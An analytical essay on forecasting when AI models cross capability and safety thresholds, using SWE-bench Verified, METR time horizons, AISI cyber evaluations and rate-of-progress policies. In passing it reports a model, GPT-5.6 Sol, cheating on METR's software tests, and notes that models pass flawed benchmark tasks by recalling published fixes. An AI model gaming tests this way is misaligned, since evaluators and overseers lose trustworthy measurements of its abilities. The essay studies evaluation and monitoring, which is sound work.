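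The scenario AI 2027, from April 2025, predicted faster progress on the same software test. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that it had the best score reaching 85 percent by the end of August 2025, but the actual score was about 75 percent. Another commenter read the scenario's accelerating curve for METR's time horizon as showing four hours at 80 percent reliability by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes in August, so the horizon would have had to grow almost tenfold in under five months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours that November, but only at 50 percent reliability, and METR's 80 percent horizons had typically been about a fifth as long as its 50 percent horizons.

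### A 90 percent threshold on a flawed test

Pimpale and colleagues expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to reach 90 percent around March 2026. In April, Anthropic reported 93.9 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. The forecast seems to have been only about a month early, but an audit OpenAI published in February 2026 makes the result hard to interpret.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. OpenAI examined 138 that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 tasks, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 tasks make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark, so a model that solved every task correctly but failed all the flawed tests would score 83.6 percent, below a 90 percent threshold.

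A model can score above this ceiling, because the original programmers' fixes pass the tests. It can pass by guessing a detail that the test requires but the task description omits, or by remembering the published fix. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A score of 93.9 percent leaves only about 30 failures, so Mythos Preview must have passed at least 50 or so of the flawed tests, though the score doesn't show how.

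Suppose instead that the threshold were 90 percent of the 418 tasks in which OpenAI did not find a flaw, or 376 tasks. A model that solved that many and failed all the flawed tasks would have a published score of 75 percent, about what the best model had reached in August 2025. The crossing date could therefore be August 2025 or April 2026, depending on how the forecaster treats the flawed tasks, and improving the curve would not remove that eight-month gap.

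The flaws also affect the shape of the fitted curve. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a ceiling of 100 percent, which puts a score of 80.9 percent well below the top. With a ceiling of 83.6 percent, the same score is near the top of the S-shaped curve, where scores rise slowly. A forecaster in early 2026 who corrected the ceiling but ignored memorised fixes would have predicted that models would never reach 90 percent.

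### METR's seven-month doubling

METR first published its forecast in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the original version of the time-horizon paper. The paper fitted the same kind of line to models from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95 percent interval of 171 to 249 days. It projected that models would reach a horizon of one working month between late 2028 and early 2031.

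That date is still in the future, but the doubling time also implies horizons for models released since. The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025 and extends the trend at 212 days per doubling. It also shows the 104-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for the models of 2024 alone. The last two columns give METR's later measurements, with 95 percent intervals. All horizons are in hours.

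| Model | Doubling every 212 days | Doubling every 104 days | Measured, old suite | Measured, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.7 | 2.9 | 2.3 (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.4 | 6.1 | 4.8 (1.8–21) | 5.3 (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.0 | 9.9 | – | 12 (5–66) |

Progress was faster than the 212-day trend in every row, even though starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already above the fitted line, favours that trend. The 104-day trend came much closer, but it was based on a handful of models, and the authors' doubts about it were reasonable at the time.

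Whether the slower trend clearly failed for the two models of 2025 depends on the test suite. Both models' intervals include its forecast on the old suite but exclude it on the new one, although the models hadn't changed. The new intervals exclude the forecast only narrowly, and would include it if METR's correction of March 2026 lowered both by the full 20 percent.

Claude Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence that time horizons have grown faster than the original trend. Even the fast end of that trend's interval, 171 days per doubling, projects a time horizon of only about four hours for the model. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval was 5 to 66 hours, and that its estimate was twice that of the previous leader, the two-month-older GPT-5.2. But he concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration is real or a statistical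 artefact, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks and left METR with little evidence for an upper limit. That problem mostly affects the upper end of the interval, and the four-hour projection is below the lower end. Still, excluding METR's public tasks cuts the central estimate to about seven hours, and would presumably reduce the lower end too.

By then the suite had few difficult tasks left, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded version as nearly saturated. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, the point above which METR considers its measurements unreliable. If accurate, that estimate is high enough to reject the 212-day trend, which implies less than four hours for April 2026, but it can't distinguish the 104-day trend, which implies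 about 15 hours, from a much faster one.

The June results for GPT-5.6 Sol don't show whether the 104-day trend was accurate. The trend gives 25 hours for the model's release date. METR's estimate is 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, which would make the trend too fast, and 71 hours if those attempts are left out, which would make it too slow. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that METR nevertheless judged the model to be below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

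In September, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR used the results to assess how far the model might speed up AI research at Anthropic, rather than to add a point to the earlier time-horizon series. In November, METR resumed its time-horizon measurements with a harder suite of tasks, and Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Results on the new suite can test the old forecast directly only if METR also measures enough earlier models on it.

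Models since 2024 improved faster than the original forecast, with a doubling time of 109 days on the old suite and 89 days on the new one. The long-run doubling time was still 196 days in January 2026, so anyone who checked only that figure would have thought the forecast was on track.

The newer measurements also bring forward the date when models would reach a one-month horizon (167 hours), which is 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Even at the original pace of 212 days per doubling, models would reach it in April 2028, before the projected range begins. At four months per doubling, they would reach it in May 2027. Starting instead from the seven hours measured without public tasks, the 212-day pace gives September 2028. Much of the forecast's error therefore already comes from its starting level, regardless of the future pace.

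*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an early 2026 post by a METR employee, also describes forecasts that proved hard to sustain, in this case software forecasts that felt much too conservative only a month after the author made them. At the time of the forecasts, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, about five hours, and the 2019–2025 pace implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By February, Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, which was more than half of that growth measured in doublings.

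### AISI's cyber forecasts

An estimated doubling time can change within months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI, tracks the length of self-contained hacking tasks that the best models complete with 80 percent reliability, using at most 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated from an exponential fit that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

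If D is the doubling time, the wait for a threshold is

wait = D · log₂(threshold / current horizon)

An error in the doubling time, D, shifts the projected crossing date more when more doublings remain. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80 percent reliability. A hypothetical threshold of eight hours at the same reliability was 30 times as high, or 4.9 doublings away.

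| Doubling time | Wait from September 2025 | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (estimate of November 2025) | 39 months | January 2029 |
| 4.7 months (estimate of February 2026) | 23 months | August 2027 |
| 5.0 months (slowest with one model left out) | 25 months | October 2027 |
| 4.1 months (fastest with one model left out) | 20 months | June 2027 |

Revising the doubling time brings the crossing forward by 16 months. The last two rows come from AISI's check of whether the February estimate depended on any single model. The estimate seemed stable, since leaving out any one model moved the crossing date by no more than about three months. But AISI could only leave out models that already existed, so the check could not show how the next two would change the estimate.

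By May 2026, Mythos Preview had solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 had done the same on five of them. By these raw results, models had already crossed the hypothetical threshold, more than a year before the date implied by the February estimate and more than two and a half years before the date implied by November's. But six tasks are weak evidence. AISI had few human completion times for them, and its longest task took only 12 hours, so it couldn't tell how quickly the models' reliability would fall on longer ones. AISI left open whether the two results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

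AISI describes its fit as neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and says the evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold. The token limit, which keeps models comparable over time, is one reason for caution. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. An attacker who uses more tokens could therefore reach a threshold before the official series does.

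Versions of a model with the same name can also differ in ability. After publishing results for Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version, which completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks, including one that no model had solved before. In a series with one score per named model, the date and score for Mythos Preview would depend on which version AISI had tested.

### Predicting horizons from other benchmarks

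In February 2026, one forecaster estimated the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex before METR published them. The forecaster added four newer tests to the Epoch Capabilities Index, then fitted a line relating the index to the logarithm of METR's horizon for eight models released since o3. Followers on social media had guessed about 8 hours for Opus and 9 for Codex. The fitted line gave a similar estimate for Codex but a much higher one for Opus, mainly because of Opus's score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles.

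Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark results. When the forecaster added this one model, the fit rated ARC-AGI-2 as easier than before and SWE-Bench Pro, a harder software test, as more difficult. Opus's best result now counted for much less, and its estimate fell slightly below Codex's, although neither model's scores had changed. Gemini had the highest estimate, at 11 hours.

A single model can do this because the index estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of tests together. If few models have taken a test, one strong new result can change the test's estimated difficulty, and therefore the estimated ability of every model that took it. Converting ability into a predicted horizon magnifies the change. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, lowering a model's estimated ability by 0.1 units shortens its predicted horizon by about 30 percent.

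The forecaster suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had published only their models' better results, and so lowered both predictions by judgement. Before the Gemini results, the forecaster guessed 8.7 hours for Opus. METR's interval for Opus was too wide to show whether the original fit, the revised fit or the forecaster's judgement was best.

### Errors from the curve and from the test

The curve caused the clearest errors in the forecasts by METR and AISI, which both extended a pace that was too slow. A later METR investigation suggests why progress at one company was faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. At 1.9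 times the old pace, a threshold that had been 24 months away would take about 13 months to reach, with a range of 9 to 16. AI 2027, by contrast, assumed too much acceleration for 2025.

The flaws in SWE-bench Verified, the change in METR's suite and the disputed scores of GPT-5.6 Sol are problems with the tests. They affect both the forecasts and the scores used to check them, so they can make a forecast look more or less accurate than it was. The attempt to predict horizons from other benchmarks had errors in both the test and the forecast, because its curve depended on difficulty estimates that one new model could overturn.

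In nearly all these cases, the decisive results came from models scoring near the top of the test, where few tasks are left to tell them apart. A forecast of when models will cross a high threshold is therefore hardest to check as they approach it. Evaluators can reduce this problem by adding harder tasks early and running older models on them while those models are still available, but more precise forecasts don't solve it.

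The forecasts also provide less evidence than their number suggests. METR and AISI tested many of the same models on related skills, and Claude Mythos Preview appears in three of the cases. AISI noted that METR's data implied a doubling time of 4.2 months, close to its own estimate of 4.7. That agreement supports the measurements, but it also means one change in how companies train models could explain why both earlier forecasts were too slow. All the outcomes fall within about a year, and most concern programming or hacking.

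Later results have tested only about two of the forecasters' 95 percent intervals, too few to show whether such intervals are reliable. The interval for SWE-bench Verified contained the reported crossing date, but later models improved faster than METR's range of doubling times implied. Even if such intervals were perfectly calibrated, at least one of two independent forecasts would miss about 10 percent of the time. Pimpale and colleagues' interval for expert-level machine-learning research spans almost eight years, so it will be hard to prove wrong. It would take about 40 independent forecasts to tell with reasonable confidence whether intervals labelled 95 percent contain the outcome 95 percent of the time or only 80.

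## Reporting a projection to people who must act on it

The forecast of when models would reach 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified was off by one month or by seven, depending on how one treats the benchmark's flawed tasks. Nobody had set a rule for those tasks in advance. To make a report usable, the forecaster has to settle such questions before the results arrive and include enough detail for readers to disagree with the forecast.

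Costa proposes a minimum "forecast packet". It states the target and the models it applies to, the benchmark's version and any link to earlier versions, and the exact model, scaffold, tools, judge and computing budget. It also covers missing observations, how far the sources depend on one another, and a backtest whose rules the forecaster froze beforehand. This list concentrates on measurement. It doesn't ask which curves the forecaster tried, or how likely it is that models never reach the threshold. With those added, a report on a threshold crossing should contain:

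1. the exact test, its version, and the threshold on it
2. the models in the series, the rule for choosing them, and any models left out
3. the elicitation: scaffold, tools and computing budget
4. the scale, and every curve tried, with the crossing date from each
5. the interval, and what it leaves out
6. the probability of no crossing by a stated date
7. the backtest error at the same distance ahead as the forecast
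8. a rule for deciding later whether the forecast was right

The kind of task can matter more than the choice of curve. A main contributor to METR's time-horizon paper notes that the same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. A factor of 40 is more than five doublings, or almost two years of progress at four months per doubling. A target such as "a time horizon of one month" is therefore incomplete unless the report names the kind of task.

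The contributor also gives a reason to list every curve. In the AI Futures Project's model of AI timelines, one parameter controls how much easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. Changing it can move the projected date of the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on the parameter's value. A reader who sees only one of those dates can't know how much the date depends on that parameter.

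The rule for judging the forecast has to define what counts as a crossing when a score is uncertain. For example, by METR's first estimate, Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed a four-hour threshold if the rule uses the central estimate, but not if it requires the whole interval to be above four hours.

### A model report and a bad one

For the invented scores, a short report could read as follows.

> The forecast uses the scores of seven successive models that took version 1 of the test, one every half-year, with the same tools and computing budget. Their scores rose from 10 to 41 percent. Models should reach 60 percent between 14 and 23 months after the last score. A straight line in logits gives 14 months, a quadratic in percentages 16, and a straight line in percentages 23. Together, their 95 percent intervals span 10 to 31 months. The forecasters, by judgement, give the logit line half the weight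 and the other two a quarter each. They also tried a cubic (20 months) and a quartic (12 months), but rejected both because their intervals have no upper limit. The intervals allow for noise in the scores, but not for changes in the pace of progress, better tools, faulty tasks or models that developers haven't released. Based on the curves alone, the chance that no model reaches 60 percent within 36 months is about 1 percent. The forecasters raise it to 10 percent to allow for a plateau. When fitted to only the first four scores, the logit line put the score 18 months later 3 points too high, and the other two curves put it 6 points too low, which is about seven months of progress. The forecasters give no date for 80 percent, because the three curves range from 30 to 46 months and a backtest 30 months ahead would have only two scores to fit. The forecast is right if the first public model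 to score at least 60 percent on version 1, with the same tools and budget, comes out 10 to 31 months after the last score. The forecasters put the probability of this at about 88 percent. The forecast is void if nobody runs version 1 on new models.

The 88 percent is lower than the intervals' 95 percent because it allows for a plateau. Stating the probability also lets others score the forecast, commonly by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). This is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe. Proper scoring rules are one of the two kinds of test that Costa recommends for the backtest.

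A bad report on the same data might say only that "AI will reach 60 percent in 12 months (R² = 0.994)". The quartic does give 12 months, but it would have given 20 if the last model had scored 40 instead of 41, and 9 if it had scored 42. The straight line fitted to the percentages varies only between 22 and 24 months under the same changes. The high R² makes the forecast look more stable than it is, and readers can't tell from the report that the forecaster could have chosen another degree.

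### Acting on an early quantile

Someone who has to prepare for a crossing needs a single date to work towards. A quantile is the date by which the crossing has a given chance of having happened. The best quantile depends on how harmful it would be to be ready too early or too late, so the median is often the wrong choice.

Suppose a developer needs safeguards in place before models cross 60 percent. Each month that the safeguards stand ready too soon costs $1 million, and each month without them after the crossing costs $9 million. Let F be the chance that the crossing has happened by the planned date. Postponing that date by a month saves $1 million with probability 1 − F and costs $9 million with probability F. Postponement pays until the two balance:

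9F = 1 − F, and therefore F = 0.10

More generally, F = E/(E + L), where E is the monthly cost of being early and L is the monthly cost of being late. The median is therefore the best single forecast only if E and L are equal. *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) shows that quantiles remain the best single forecasts under a wider class of costs.

With the weights in the model report, the chance of a crossing reaches 10 percent about 12.5 months after the last score. Aiming for the median of 15.5 months instead would raise the expected cost by a little under $6 million. A new model is due at 12 months, so the developer should have safeguards ready for it. If they take nine months to build, the developer has to start work within three months of the last score.

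The early quantile also depends less on the weights than the median does. If the percentage line gets half the weight instead, the median moves from 15.5 to 20 months, but the 10 percent quantile moves only to about 13. Nearly all of the early probability comes from the logit line and the quadratic, which both mixtures include. Forecasters who disagree about the most likely date can therefore still agree on when to prepare.

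In the same calculation, having the safeguards ready six months sooner still, at 6.5 months, would add about $5 million to the expected cost. That figure leaves out the damage to credibility, which is harder to measure. If a preparer uses the 10 percent quantile, nine times out of ten the date will arrive before any model has crossed the threshold, which looks like a string of false alarms to people who heard only the date. The blogger thezvi recalls in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-2 as a precaution. He writes that this "sounds funny now" because the model was harmless, but he considers the concern highly reasonable at the time.

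E, the monthly cost of being early, should include lost credibility. If that triples E to $3 million, the best quantile rises to 25 percent, but the date moves by only one to two months, to about 14 months with the first set of weights and 15 with the second. Dividing the preparation into stages helps more. The developer can start cheap, reversible steps, such as design work and hiring, at the early quantile, and leave the expensive ones until a model's score confirms the trend. The report should give the probability with the date, so that readers don't assume the projection was wrong if the date passes before a model crosses the threshold.

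### How monitoring adds delay

If evaluators test every six months, even a perfect test reveals a crossing three months late on average. Imperfect tests add to this delay.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled the problem. They place all dangers on one scale and order the tests by the level each can detect. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test has detected, so it can fall below the true level but never exceed it. If tests detect danger at a constant rate k per unit of the scale, the chance that they have all missed a crossing, once the true level is Δ units above the threshold, is

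e^(−kΔ)

The estimate soon settles at an average of 1/k below the truth. Repeating the old tests doesn't help, because in the model their results persist. New information comes only from new tests or from tests at levels that AI has newly reached.

The examples use a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5 and a true level that rises by one unit per time step. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the published results, so the table labels these tests strong and weak, respectively. In the last two rows, the detection rate falls to 0.1 when the level is above 6.

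| Tests | Chance of missing the crossing entirely | Average delay if detected (time steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | almost none | 0.5 |
| Weak at every level | just under 10% | 1.5 |
| Strong up to level 6 | about 10% | just under 0.5 |
| Weak up to level 6 | 40% | 1.27 |

When weak tests become sparser above level 6, the average delay in detecting a crossing falls from 1.5 to 1.27 steps, even though monitoring is much worse. The average falls because it counts only detected crossings, and those that would have taken longest to detect are now missed. An evaluator who reports the average delay should therefore also report the share of crossings missed. If the threshold is above the level where testing becomes sparser, the chance of missing the crossing is over 80 percent for both strong and weak tests.

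Projections can also be wrong because past scores understate the models' ability. Bova and colleagues warn that forecasters who rely on past estimates carry the errors forward, and may predict a sudden rise in danger much too late. Suppose the invented tests had understated ability by an amount that grew steadily from zero for the first model to 6 points for the last. The line through the true values would reach 60 percent after 14 months instead of 23. The published scores would still lie close to a straight line, so the residuals would not reveal the error.

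Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a testing budget between dangers near the current level and more severe ones. Testing only near the current level lets the bias grow, while testing only around a distant threshold gives little warning that the threshold is getting close. Their model leaves out false positives, so it can't be used to estimate how many false alarms extra tests would cause. They did not try to estimate real detection rates, and they doubt that the model's assumptions hold in practice.

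### Thresholds on the rate of progress

Some safety policies set thresholds for the speed of AI progress instead of a score. OpenAI's policy refers to a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's refers to two years of ordinary progress in one, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common version, in which a model causes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. If r₀ is the ordinary rate per year, both policies then imply the same amount of extra progress:

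(5 − 1) · r₀ · ¼ year = (2 − 1) · r₀ · 1 year

To measure the rate, they divide the gain in a company's capability score C between two of its record-setting models by the time between the releases:

r = (C_new − C_old)/(t_new − t_old)

The threshold is crossed if r/r₀ is at least 5 and the releases are at least three months apart. Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. That makes r 43.6 points a year. The baseline r₀ was the slope between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 16.4 points a year, so the ratio was 2.66. Comparing with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 152, gives 3.29, but that model came out only 61 days before Mythos Preview, short of the three-month minimum.

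Both slopes in each ratio come from two points, so there are no residuals from which to estimate their error. If each score has an independent error of typical size σ, the typical error of the slope is

√2 · σ/(t_new − t_old)

With an illustrative σ of 2 points, the error in the annual rate is 17 points over 61 days, which is more than the baseline rate itself, and nearly 8 points over 134 days. The three-month minimum limits this noise but doesn't remove it. Small differences in reading scores off a chart also affect the result. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post, puts Opus 4.6 at about 153 instead of 152, which would lower the ratio from 3.29 to 2.93.

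In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead fitted two connected lines to its record-setting models and compared their slopes. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the lines met. The LessWrong post gives the slopes for both values. A comment on the post quotes a later Anthropic fit to eight models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. If the scale stayed the same, using that slope as the baseline also raises the two-point ratios.

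| Recent slope measured from | Method | Recent slope (points a year) | Baseline slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | two models | 43.6 | 16.4 | 2.66 |
| Opus 4.6 | two models | 53.9 | 16.4 | 3.29 |
| Opus 4.5 | two models, fitted baseline | 43.6 | 13.6 | 3.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | two models, fitted baseline | 53.9 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Opus 4.5 | two connected lines | 28.8 | 15.5 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | two connected lines | 67.4 | 15.7 | 4.3 |

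All six ratios are below 5, so the finding that Mythos Preview did not cross the proposed threshold is fairly secure. To reach 5, it would have needed to score 30 points above Opus 4.5 instead of 16. A limit of 2, closer to Anthropic's policy, would have been much harder to apply, because the ratios fall on both sides of it. Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused a doubling, mainly because it traced the gains to human research through interviews with its staff. It acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least substantiate publicly.

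Another weakness is that a slope calculated only from record-setting models can reflect a jump but miss a later return to trend. According to the Anthropic statement quoted in the comment, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend, while the next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1.0 point above it. Opus 4.7 was left out of the slope calculation because it scored lower than Mythos Preview. It would help to report the distance above the trend as well as the slope. For Mythos Preview, 5.8 points equals about five months of progress at 13.6 points a year.

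Developers can also change the ratio by changing the release date. If Anthropic had released the same model 30 days later, its ratio would have been 2.18 instead of 2.66. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this loophole and suggest outside audits, ideally based on the date the company first had the model. They also point out that the ratio measures progress made before the new model could assist with research, so it can't show how much that model will speed up its successors. They consider this acceptable for a minimum standard, and argue that faster progress might justify extra safeguards whatever its cause.

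A threshold for the rate of improvement is even harder to project than a threshold for the score, because the forecast depends on the curvature of the fit. The quadratic fitted to the invented scores starts by rising 3.8 points per half-year. It would reach five times that rate almost 13 years after the last score, when its predicted score would be far above 100 percent. If progress isn't accelerating, which is also consistent with the scores, it would never reach that rate.

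### When to refit

The forecaster should add new scores to the fit as they arrive. The forecaster should also name in the report the events that would warrant re-examining the curve or the data, so that nobody can later choose a convenient moment to revise.

When a test gets a new version or an index adds benchmarks, the forecaster should stop adding scores until several earlier models have results on both the old and new versions, then refit the whole series. In a walk-forward check, Anthropic recalculated its index at each past release using only the data available then, which showed whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time.

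A score outside the prediction interval is another reason to revisit the projection. In the invented example, the next model is due six months after the last score, and the 95 percent prediction intervals for its score are 40 to 50 percent for the percentage line, 42 to 53 for the quadratic and 44 to 55 for the logit line. A score of 52 would count against the percentage line only. A score of 60 would fall outside all three intervals, and the forecaster should then check for new tools, leaked answers or cheating before choosing another curve. Even a correct curve's interval will miss about one score in twenty, or one a decade at two models a year, so a single narrow miss is a weak reason to abandon the curve.

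Evaluators need a new test once models saturate the current one, and ideally sooner. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left the model's score very uncertain. If the invented test had 100 tasks, a model at the 80 percent threshold would leave only 20 unsolved, so the evaluators should add harder tasks soon after models pass 60 percent.

After any refit, the forecaster should keep the old forecast public and score it under its original rule. The baseline for a rate threshold should also stay fixed. Anterola and colleagues set the baseline period in advance, because a baseline that included each new acceleration would keep rising, and progress could become many times faster without ever crossing the threshold.
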